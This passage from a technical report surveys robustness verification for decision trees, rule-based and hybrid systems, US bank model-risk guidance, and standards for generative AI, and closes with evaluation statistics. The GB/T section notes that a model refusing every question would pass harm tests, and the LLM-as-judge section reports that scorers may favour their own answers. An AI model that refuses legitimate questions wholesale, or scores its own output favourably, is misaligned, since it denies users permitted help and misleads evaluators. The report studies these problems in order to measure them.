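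The Commission justifies the exclusion by treating long and established use as a sign that a method doesn't go beyond basic data processing. Long use can mean that people know how to check a model, but it doesn't make the model's mistakes harmless. The boundary would also be difficult to defend, because if the bank added a hidden layer of two neurons to its model, the result would be a shallow neural network that probably counts as AI, even if the bank approved exactly the same applicants.

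### The proposal for ISO/IEC 24029-5

The proposed Part 5 of the robustness series could settle how the series' methods apply to other models. ISO/IEC (2024) registered it in May 2024 as a preliminary work item at stage 00.00, ISO's first stage, with the title "Applicability of the methodology to other artificial intelligence algorithms". It was still at that stage in December 2024, and it is unclear whether the committee has taken it further. The title suggests that Part 5 would study where the existing methods work, but not which other algorithms it would cover.

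Until such a document exists, developers have to work this out for themselves. The next table gives an answer for each of the main techniques in the draft of Part 3, based on what it needs from a model.

| Technique | Logistic regression | Trees and groups of trees | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Works | Works | Works |
| Known perturbations, such as added typing errors | Works | Works | Works |
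| Attacks that use gradients | Work | Fail | Fail |
| Lipschitz constant estimated from gradients | Works | Misleading | Misleading |
| Entropy of predicted probabilities | Works | Works if the model reports probabilities | Usually impossible |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The techniques that compare inputs with outputs work on any model, but dropout sampling needs dropout layers. An evaluator can measure how much the trees in a forest disagree about an input, but that is a different test and needs its own threshold.

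Gradient methods fail on decision trees because a tree's output is constant within each region of the input space and jumps at the boundaries. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attack can't use it to choose a direction. A Lipschitz constant estimated from these gradients would also be zero, wrongly implying that no perturbation could change the output. An evaluator who ran neural network software on a tree without checking for this could report a fragile model as perfectly robust.

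Support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest margin they can, fall between these cases. A linear one classifies inputs by the sign of a weighted sum, so the formula for logistic regression also gives its radius. Other versions draw curved boundaries by comparing a new input with selected training examples. Their outputs are usually smooth, so gradient attacks work, but proofs require bounds on curved functions.

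For example, suppose a machine with one input x chooses class A whenever

s = exp(−x²) + exp(−(x − 1)²) − 1.2

is positive. For x between 0.2 and 0.8, the lowest value of s is 0.29. Interval arithmetic takes the lowest value of each exponential separately and gets −0.15, which is inconclusive. If the evaluator splits the range at 0.5, the lower bound rises to 0.11 and the proof succeeds. The approach is the one that verification tools use on neural networks.

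### Exact robustness of one tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs. Each branch ends in a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose a tree assigns class A if x₁ is below 0.5. Otherwise, it assigns A if x₂ is below 0.3 and B if not. This tree assigns the point (0.7, 0.6) to class B.

| Leaf | Class | Change needed from (0.7, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0.5 | A | x₁ falls by more than 0.2 |
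| x₁ at least 0.5, x₂ below 0.3 | A | x₂ falls by more than 0.3 |
| x₁ at least 0.5, x₂ at least 0.3 | B | None |

If every input can change by up to the same amount, the exact robustness radius is 0.2, the smaller of the two changes that lead to class A. When reaching a leaf requires changing several inputs, the largest change determines the distance to that leaf, because all the inputs can change at once. The point (0.4, 0.1) is in class A, and reaching the only leaf for class B requires raising x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.2, so the radius is again 0.2.

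*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes this method and shows that its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. Each leaf corresponds to a box, a range of values for each input, and the algorithm finds the nearest box with a different class. It always gives an exact answer.

The radius still has to be compared with realistic changes. If x₁ comes from a sensor with an error of up to 0.05, a radius of 0.2 is ample. With an error of up to 0.3, the same tree could give the wrong class. Someone who knows the sensor has to supply the error bound, as with a neural network.

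### Why groups of trees are harder

A single tree is often less accurate than a group of trees, called an ensemble. In a random forest, many trees vote. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the model adds up the scores from all the trees.

Suppose three trees, each with a single split, vote on the point (0.7, 0.6). The first votes A if x₁ is below 0.55, the second if x₁ is above 0.85, and the third if x₂ is below 0.3, so all three vote B at this point. A change of slightly more than 0.15 can switch either the first tree or the second, but not both, because x₁ can't be below 0.55 and above 0.85 at the same time. To change the majority, an attacker has to switch the third tree and one of the others, so the true radius is 0.3, twice what analyzing each tree separately suggests.

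An exact method must therefore determine which leaves a single input can reach together. One hundred trees with 32 leaves each have more than 10¹⁵⁰ combinations of leaves. Most are impossible, but no known method quickly finds the worst possible combination for every ensemble. The problem is NP-complete, as is exact verification of ReLU networks. Chen and colleagues show that it becomes manageable when the model has only a few input features.

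For larger problems, they merge a few trees at a time and calculate a radius that is guaranteed to be safe but may be smaller than the true one. The table gives some of their results for boosted trees, with all inputs scaled from 0 to 1. The exact figures come from mixed integer linear programming, a general method for solving problems with yes-or-no choices. The exact figures for the digits and particle collisions are averages over 50 examples, and the other results are averages over 500.

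| Data | Exact radius | Time per example | Guaranteed radius | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 0.210 | 0.012 seconds | 0.208 | 0.001 seconds |
| Spam web pages | 0.00076 | 47 seconds | 0.0005 | 0.4 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 0.011 | 6 minutes | 0.011 | 5 seconds |
| Handwritten digits, robust training | 0.264 | 10 minutes | 0.253 | 13 seconds |
| Particle collisions | 0.0028 | 68 minutes | 0.0022 | 1.3 seconds |

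Training made a large difference here, as it does for neural networks. Robust training increased the average radius for digits 24-fold, although both models were boosted trees.

The same experiments show that an attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. On the spam data, an attack that used only the model's answers needed an average change of 0.027 to alter the class, about 36 times the true radius. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents an attack designed for these models, but even a better attack only gives an upper limit on a model's robustness and can't prove that smaller changes are safe.

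Tree ensembles take much longer to verify as they grow. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) tested forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths of 3 to 9. Verification time grew exponentially, or nearly as steeply, with both the number of trees and their depth. Using a tenth of the trees made verification between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. Training methods that reached good accuracy quickly typically produced models that were slow to verify.

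Gerlach and colleagues set the perturbation size so that an attacker could overturn about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct answers. This is useful for comparing training methods, but it would be a poor basis for an assurance claim, because a particular forest's weakness doesn't show how much a sensor reading or a loan application will vary in practice. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 instead derives perturbations from the intended domain.

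Developers can also build ensembles that are easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees use well-separated thresholds for the same input. In the three-tree example, the thresholds for x₁ are 0.30 apart. If x₁ can move by 0.1 in either direction, its range is 0.2 wide and can't contain both thresholds. Moving an input can then affect only one tree, so an assessor can analyse the trees separately and combine the results. Verification takes little longer than reading through the model. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) applies the idea to boosting.

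### Proving physical properties of trees

Formal methods can also check whether a tree-based model is consistent with known facts about the world. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) examines models that predict lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground when an earthquake makes wet soil behave like a liquid. The data came from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and included each site's groundwater depth, distance to a free face such as a river bank, slope and strength of shaking.

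Kumar wrote four conditions as logical formulas over a bounded domain. One was that the model should never predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. Another was that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. The other two ruled out spreading at weakly shaken sites far from a free face, one of them only on nearly flat ground. For each condition, a solver then searched for an input that broke it.

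The main model had 100 boosted trees and was 82.5% accurate, but it violated all four conditions. The solver found each counterexample within a second. In one, the predicted risk fell when shaking increased from 0.42 to 0.52 times the acceleration of gravity. Ordinary test data were unlikely to reveal some of these failures, because only four sites combined a long distance with weak shaking.

Kumar then retrained the model so that greater shaking could only raise the prediction, and greater groundwater depth or distance could only lower it. This model satisfied the condition on shaking. Because it adds up the scores of its trees, Kumar could prove this by checking each tree separately, which took 0.6 seconds in total, compared with 480 seconds for a direct proof. But the model still broke the other three conditions, and its accuracy fell to 69.3%. The best result came from another kind of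 tree-based model, which satisfied three of the four conditions with an accuracy of 67.2%.

That is a large loss of accuracy. About 58% of the sites had no spreading, so a model that always predicted "no spreading" would be about 58% accurate. Kumar set the limits for this dataset and doesn't present them as universal, so an engineer would also have to check whether they are right before rejecting the more accurate model.

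Kumar's work followed the same steps as ISO/IEC 24029-2 and required the same care with arithmetic. The tree software used 32-bit numbers and the solver used exact ones, so Kumar converted the thresholds to matching values and ran every counterexample on the actual model. The method can therefore be used on trees, although the standard's scope doesn't include them.

### Hand-written rules

EU law can treat a program built on hand-written rules as AI or as ordinary software, depending on how the program uses the rules. Suppose two hospitals have programs that use the same 50 dosing rules and recommend the same dose for every patient. One program has the rules written as plain if-then statements. The other stores them in a knowledge base, and an inference engine selects the relevant rules and combines their conclusions.

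The first program may not count as AI under the European Commission's guidelines because it only executes rules that people defined. The second resembles the early medical expert systems that the Commission counts as AI. The Commission also mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems" elsewhere in the guidelines but does not explain how to recognise one. Both hospitals need evidence that the rules are correct, whether or not their programs count as AI.

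Ordinary software assurance suits both programs. Engineers can review each rule, trace it to a medical guideline, run every branch and keep a record of changes. A rule set that they can review in full would normally belong in technology class I of ISO/IEC TR 5469. The danger often lies in a case that the rule writers forgot, so the main concern differs from that for a trained model.

Suppose a hospital sorts patients by three rules. A temperature of at least 39 °C means "urgent", a temperature below 38 °C means "routine", and a heart rate above 120 means "urgent". The conditions divide patients into six groups.

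| Temperature | Heart rate up to 120 | Heart rate above 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 38 °C | Routine | Routine and urgent |
| From 38 °C to below 39 °C | No rule | Urgent |
| 39 °C or more | Urgent | Urgent |

The rules conflict for patients with a normal temperature and a fast heartbeat, and none of them covers patients with a moderate fever and a slower heartbeat. A test suite could execute all three rules and reach 100% coverage without including a patient from either group. Coverage tools measure how much of the existing code the tests run, so they can't detect a missing rule.

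If a table like this one has only a few conditions, engineers can check every combination. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions produce about a million combinations, which a computer can still list. Sixty produce more than a billion billion, which is too many to list, but a solver can search for an input that satisfies none of the rules or that satisfies two rules with different answers. This works like the search for counterexamples in Kumar's tree models.

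A default answer can hide a gap in the rules. If the software returns "routine" whenever no rule applies, a patient with a temperature of 38.9 °C and a heart rate of 118 who is not covered by any rule goes into the routine queue without warning. Passing such patients to a nurse would be safer, and the hospital could count these cases to find out which rules to add.

Robustness to small changes needs a different interpretation for rule-based systems. A bank that refuses loans to anyone under 18 must change its answer on the applicant's eighteenth birthday, so a system that applies this rule correctly would fail a stability test around that date. But a patient whose temperature reads 38.9 °C on one thermometer and 39.0 °C on another should probably not get very different care. The people who write the rules have to state which thresholds should be sharp, and how the system should handle measurement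 errors near the other thresholds.

Rule-based programs also need protection against invalid inputs. If a nurse enters a normal temperature in Fahrenheit, 98.6, the program treats it as above 39 °C and marks a healthy patient as urgent. Accepting only values from 30 °C to 45 °C would prevent this error. The program also needs a defined response to missing values, because some programs read them as zero.

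These checks don't prove that the medical knowledge is right. To test this, the hospital can take a sample of patients and compare the system's recommendations with the judgments of specialists who didn't write the rules, and with what later happened to the patients. It has to repeat the test when medical practice changes, because the rules stay the same until someone edits them.

### Hybrid systems

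Many products combine learned models with rules. It is not entirely clear how much of such a product the draft of Part 3 covers. Its introduction refers to AI systems that "comprise neural networks", which could include the whole hybrid, but its scope clause mentions only the robustness of neural networks. A developer who assessed the network alone could therefore claim to follow the scope while missing a failure in the connection between the network and the rules.

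The decision tree from the earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose a neural network reads x₁ from a scanned document and a clerk enters x₂ correctly. The true values are 0.7 and 0.6, so the correct class is B. If the network's reading is never wrong by more than 0.15, the tree will still return B, because its radius is 0.2. If the error can reach 0.25, the network could read 0.45 and the tree would return A. An assessor therefore has to compare a limit on the network's error with the tree's radius.

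Tests of inputs and outputs work on the complete product. A gradient attack on the final class fails because the tree blocks the gradient, but this failure is not evidence of safety. An attacker with access to the network can still use its gradients to push the reading of x₁ below 0.5 and change the class. A solver can handle a ReLU network and a tree together in a proof because both break down into cases with linear conditions, but the number of cases can become very large.

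A simple rule can sometimes guarantee a property even when nobody can verify the network. Suppose the last step in a bank's software rejects any automatic loan above €10,000, whatever the model recommends. Engineers can prove that the limit holds by checking that every decision passes through the rule. The guarantee would be lost if the rule ran before the model, or if a clerk's screen let decisions bypass it. It also doesn't cover loans below the limit.

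### Guidance for models in US banks

US bank regulators have long written guidance for models in general rather than for each type. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that uses theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition covered logistic regressions, forests of decision trees and neural networks. It also covered methods based entirely on expert judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. Regulators also expected banks to keep rigorous controls on qualitative methods outside the definition.

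Validation had three main parts, which apply to any model:

- An evaluation of conceptual soundness asks whether the design and the choice of variables make sense.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether customers, products or markets have changed.
- Outcomes analysis compares predictions with events, for example a predicted default rate of 3% with an actual rate of 5%.

People who had no stake in the model's approval were supposed to do most of this work. SR 11-7 also called for a review of each model at least once a year.

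On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2, narrows the definition to "complex" quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software that is not based on such theories. Generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) are also out of scope because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. Other AI models remain in scope.

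| System in a bank | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression that predicts defaults | Covered | Covered if complex enough |
| Boosted trees or a neural network that predicts defaults | Covered | Covered |
| Credit score with points chosen by experts | Covered | Depends on its complexity and the theory behind it |
| Rule that refuses applicants under 18 | Outside | Outside |

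Under the new guidance, the Federal Reserve accepts that a review of the theory may suit some models, while measures of interpretability or a comparison with another model may be more practical for others. For a logistic regression, a validator could check that more missed payments raise the predicted risk. For a model made of 500 boosted trees, the validator might compare its predictions with those of the logistic regression and investigate the applicants on whom the two models disagree.

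Whatever the model, outcomes analysis can miss applicants who were wrongly refused, because a bank usually never learns whether they would have repaid. The hospital that checked only the notes marked urgent had the same problem. Validators would need other evidence, such as the results of approving a small number of applicants close to the cut-off.

The guidance is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable requirements, and regulators won't criticise a bank only for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including the generative and agentic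 systems that the new guidance leaves out.

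## Generative models

US bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance, but other bodies have written standards and laws specifically for it. A generative model produces new content, such as text, images or code. Most of the tests described so far compare an output with a correct answer or with the output for a similar input, and neither comparison works well on written text.

Suppose an online shop uses a transformer to sort customers' reviews into complaints and other comments, and later uses the same model to write replies to the complaints. The architecture and weights haven't changed, but most of the shop's old tests no longer apply.

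### Why tests for classifiers fit badly

To sort reviews, the shop can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two labels and choose the more probable label. The model then behaves like any other classifier, and the shop can measure its recall on clean and misspelt reviews.

A reply has no single correct version. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle leaked after two days, and the shop gives refunds within 30 days. An employee has written a reference reply: "We are sorry that your kettle leaks. You can return it within 30 days for a full refund." The table compares two of the model's replies with this reference.

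| Reply from the model | Words shared with the reference | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry about the leak. Send the kettle back within 30 days and we'll give you all your money back." | 7 of 19 | Yes |
| "We are sorry that your kettle leaks. You can return it within 90 days for a full refund." | 17 of 18 | No |

A measure that counts shared words would score the false reply higher than the correct one. Measures that need no reference have a similar weakness. A committee paper on the website of India's standards bureau, BIS, lists one such measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next word. The false reply is ordinary English, so it may score as well on perplexity as the correct one.

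Sampling causes another difficulty. A language model gives each possible next word a score z and usually picks one at random, with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If the only two possible words have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring word has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. Small chances of a different word add up over a whole reply. If the most likely word has a 95% chance at every position, the model writes its most likely 40-word reply only about 13% of the time.

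The ISO/IEC definition of stability, f(x′) = f(x), therefore fails even when nobody changes the input. The shop could always take the likeliest word, which makes the text repeatable apart from rounding errors at near ties. But a model that promises 90 days every time is stable and wrong. It is more useful to compare the chance of an acceptable reply before and after a perturbation. If q(x) is that chance for the review x, the quantity to measure is

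drop = q(x) − q(x′)

The reply writer's domain is also harder to describe. Both uses accept free text, so the shop can't list every possible review for either. The classifier only has to put each review into one of two classes, however strange it is. The reply writer may receive a request for legal advice, a question about a rival's kettle or a threat of self-harm, and the shop has to decide what an acceptable reply to each would be.

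Finally, one model can serve many tasks. The supplier of the shop's model may have tested it on exam questions, translation and programming without knowing that anyone would use it to explain a refund policy. A good average score on those tests is weak evidence that the model will explain the policy well, so the shop has to run its own test.

### ISO/IEC's vocabulary and testing projects

The two ISO/IEC vocabulary standards date from 2022, and the committee is adding generative AI to both. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025) adds terms to ISO/IEC 22989, and ISO/IEC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 1* (2025) adds generative AI to ISO/IEC 23053. The draft amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 is only two pages long in the version sold in Germany.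 Definitions create no duties, but later standards can use them in their scope clauses.

ISO/IEC's 42119 series on testing contains both approaches to generative AI. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) gives an overview of testing for AI systems in general. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* concerns red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a system fail. It is "technology-agnostic" and covers all types of AI system, so a team could follow the same procedure for a generative model and for a decision tree that approves loans. The tests would differ, but the team would plan, record and report them in the same way.

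ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* focuses on prompt-based systems that take in text and generate text. Its proposers argue that these systems need a different assessment because their output is less bounded and less predictable than other AI output. They also cite risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including invented facts, toxic text and the disclosure of sensitive data. Existing testing standards give only high-level guidance for any type of system, and each company uses its own methods.

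Part 8 is meant to combine red teaming with benchmarking. Evaluators fix a benchmark's target or criterion in advance, while red teamers adapt their prompts to what they find. The proposal limits red teaming to prompts, which excludes attacks on the training data, for instance. It also omits quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts, so one supplier could follow the standard with 50 prompts and another with 50,000.

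It is unclear whether the shop's first use falls within this scope. The task is the same either way, but the system produces a class if the shop reads the label probabilities directly, and takes in text and generates text if the shop prompts the model to write "complaint" or "other". The proposal lists recommender systems among its examples, which suggests that the scope was not meant to cover only long answers.

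A separate ISO/IEC project, *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications*, covers ways to measure output quality, depending on context and use.

### NIST's separate treatment of generative AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of any AI system. NIST AI 600-1 is its companion for generative AI. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or increases, and suggests more than 200 actions to manage them. One risk is confabulation, in which a system confidently presents false content, such as an invented 90-day refund policy. Others include harmful bias, loss of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. Several of these risks can also affect a classifier that labels reviews, but it can't invent a policy because it can only output one of two labels.

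NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks and defences, separating predictive AI from generative AI. It lists evasion (altering an input to cause an error), poisoning (tampering with training data) and privacy attacks under both. It lists misuse, in which someone gets a system to help with a purpose its provider forbids, only under generative AI. A tester using these lists would therefore check a generative system for one more class of attack than a predictive one.

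NIST is also preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes predictive AI as using statistics and machine learning to analyse past data and predict outcomes, for example in classification services, hiring and credit decisions. Generative AI creates content in response to prompts. AI agents make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision. The shop's transformer is predictive when it sorts reviews and generative when it replies to them. If the shop lets it issue refunds, it becomes an agent, so the same weights can fall under three overlays.

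An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", and on 20 October the project became NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. A model that predicts loan defaults is now called "predictive SI" there. The new term does not describe a system's abilities, and the five use cases are unchanged: generative systems, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for developers.

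### China's numerical pass rates

Unlike the other documents, the Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets a numerical threshold that a generative service has to meet. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), covers services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Using AI to sort a kettle shop's reviews falls outside this definition because it generates nothing for the public. Using it to write the shop's public replies would fall within the definition, although such a shop is not the standard's main target.

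At least 90% of the sampled content must be free of 31 listed risks, including political offences, discrimination, and breaches of copyright and privacy. For services with stricter safety needs, such as medical information, the list also includes inaccurate and unhelpful content. A reference-only appendix describes how to test this and other limits.

| Subject | Minimum sample | Expected result |
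|---|---|---|
| Generated content, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Generated content, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
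| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

The last refusal limit is necessary because a model that refused every question would produce no harmful content and pass the first three tests. A specialised service can narrow the range of questions its model should answer. The shop could leave out Chinese history, for example, but it would then have to add that topic to the questions the model should refuse.

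In daily use, customers might see far fewer than one harmful answer in ten from a model that just meets the limit of 90% harmless answers. The test questions come from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers every listed risk, so they are probably harder than ordinary customers' questions. The rate is also based on the model's answers before any filtering.

Sampling error can change the result for a service near the limit. If 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%. A service that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time has about a one in six chance of passing a single check. The appendix does not specify how many times to ask each question, so a tester could ask each one once and miss a harmful answer that the model gives one time in five. Results from different companies are also hard to compare if each company builds its own question bank.

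The letters "GB/T" mark the standard as recommended, but it was written to support the registration and evaluation of services, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it. The English translation's editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in a competitive industry.

### General-purpose models in EU law

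The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems that contain them. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build them into many systems. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

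Because "a wide range" is vague, the European Commission added a rough test in guidelines of July 2025. Under this test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and similar steps on decimal numbers) and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets both conditions but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, is still not general-purpose.

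The Act sets a second threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. It presumes that a model above this threshold has capabilities that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The model's provider must also evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

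For a transformer, a common estimate of the operations needed for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If the supplier trained the shop's model on 15 trillion tokens, C is about 7.2 × 10²³, which is above the first threshold and far below the second. With the same architecture and data, a model of about 111 billion parameters would reach the second.

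The shop has none of these duties if it only uses the model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens of old replies would take less than a millionth of the original computation.

The main argument for using computation is that it is easy to measure before a model is finished, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do. Better data or training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations is not noticeably safer than one trained with 10²⁵. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but only if it knows about them.

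Other duties depend on what the system does. Under Article 50, providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video as artificial in a form that software can detect, with exceptions such as help with ordinary editing. They must also ensure that people dealing directly with an AI system are told so, unless it is obvious. The review classifier triggers neither duty. If the shop's use were on the list of high-risk purposes, the duties for high-risk systems would also apply, whichever kind of model it used.

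The table gives the stage of each document in October 2026 and classifies how it treats generative models.

| Document | Stage | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053, amendments | Drafts; voting closed in November 2025; ISO/IEC European adoptions due in March 2027 | Example |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, general testing | Published in November 2025 | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red teaming | Registered project | None |
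| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, text generation | Registered project; ISO/IEC working group has prepared a draft | Scope |
| ISO/IEC 25590, output quality | Committee draft | Scope |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Final, July 2024 | Scope, as an addition to a framework for all AI |
| NIST AI 100-2, attacks | Final, March 2025 | Method, through separate lists of attacks |
| NIST control overlays | Concept paper, August 2025; outline for predictive AI only, January 2026 | Requirement, once NIST completes them |
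| GB/T 45654-2025 | In force since 1 November 2025 | Scope |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with duties since August 2025 | Scope, and requirement above 10²⁵ operations |

None of these distinctions depends on whether a model uses the transformer architecture. The same documents would apply to a company that generated text with a recurrent network, provided the model met their other conditions.

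### A robustness test for written replies

To measure whether the shop's replies are robust, an evaluator can adapt the performance-drop test by changing the wording of each review and comparing the share of acceptable replies before and after. The numbers in this example are invented.

The evaluator picks 100 complaints at random and writes four paraphrases of each. "The kettle leaked after two days" might become "Two days in, water was coming out of my new kettle". A second person checks that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, because "I want my money back" and "I might return it" call for different replies.

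Small changes in a prompt can have large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of prompts, such as the spacing and punctuation between parts. In the worst case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, now an old model, differed by 76 percentage points between formats. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua and colleagues tested seven later models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to the scoring. Rigid matching had rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, and the differences shrank considerably when a language model scored the answers instead. An evaluator who finds a large drop in accuracy should therefore read some of the failed replies before attributing it to the model.

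Next, the evaluator samples ten replies to each version of each complaint, at the temperature the shop will use. With five versions of each of 100 complaints, this gives 5,000 replies. One reply per version would not show whether a failure was typical or rare.

The evaluator scores each reply against a rubric, a written list of criteria:

- The reply gives the correct refund terms.
- It deals with the fault that the customer described.
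- It promises nothing that the shop doesn't offer.

A reply is acceptable only if it meets all three criteria. Yes-or-no criteria are easier to check than a mark out of ten, because two people can disagree widely about what a seven means. Reading 5,000 replies is slow, so the shop uses a second language model as the scorer. Some evaluations rely on people throughout. In the pilot of ARIA, a NIST programme for testing language models in realistic conditions, evaluators combined expert annotation with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

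| | Original wording | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Accepted by the scorer | 920 (92%) | 3,440 (86%) |

The measured drop is 6 points. Before trusting it, the evaluator has people apply the rubric to 500 randomly chosen replies without seeing the scorer's decisions.

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer accepts | 418 | 18 |
| Scorer rejects | 22 | 42 |

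The scorer agrees with people on 460 of the 500 replies, or 92%, but one that accepted everything would agree on 88%. The separate error rates are more useful. The scorer accepts 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. If these rates are the same for both kinds of wording, the evaluator can correct the results:

true share = (measured share − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30)

The corrected shares are 95.4% for the original wording and 86.2% for the paraphrases, a drop of 9.2 points. The scorer's errors had hidden about a third of the problem. The correction is uncertain because the 30% comes from only 60 bad replies. Allowing for that alone, the drop could be about 8 to 11 points.

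*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) tested language models as automated scorers. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the scorers could favour an answer because of its position or length, and possibly because they had written it. Current scorers may do better, but an organisation using one can't assume so. It should choose a scorer from a different supplier than the model being scored, and have people check a new sample of scores whenever the scorer changes.

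### Reporting the variation

A shop that reported 86% from 4,000 replies as if all of them were independent would make the result look too precise. Forty replies concern each complaint, and if the model misunderstands that complaint, most of the 40 will be bad. The standard error depends on two kinds of variation:

√(B / n + W / (n × m))

Suppose the variance between complaints (B) is 0.04 and the variance between replies to the same complaint (W) is 0.08. With 100 complaints (n) and 40 replies to each (m), the standard error is about 2.0 percentage points. Treating all replies as independent would give 0.5.

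Doubling the replies to 80 per complaint barely reduces the error, which stays at 2.0 points. Using 200 complaints with 20 replies each reduces it to 1.5 points without increasing the total number of replies. The evaluator should therefore use most of the budget on new complaints and sample only enough replies to each to estimate how much they vary.

NIST AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of language model evaluations, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on the particular questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, the expected score on the wider set of questions they represent. In the example, the standard error for those 100 complaints alone would be about 0.4 points, since only the variation between replies counts. The shop will receive other complaints, so it needs the larger standard error.

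NIST uses generalised linear mixed models to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. According to Future Ethics, the method can represent both the differences between questions and a model's inconsistent answers to the same question. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST also used it to estimate how much of the variation came from each source.

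A generative model's average score across paraphrases of a prompt can hide a wording that nearly always fails. Suppose the model answers four paraphrases of a customer complaint ten times each. All ten replies are acceptable for three of the paraphrases, but only one is for the fourth. The average is 78%, yet a customer who uses the fourth wording would get a bad reply about 90% of the time. The evaluator should report the score for the worst wording as well as the average.

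The lowest score among several paraphrases can also be misleading. If four paraphrases each had an 86% chance of getting an acceptable reply, the lowest score would still average about 74% with ten samples each, just by chance. The evaluator can check whether a low-scoring wording is really bad by sampling new replies to it.

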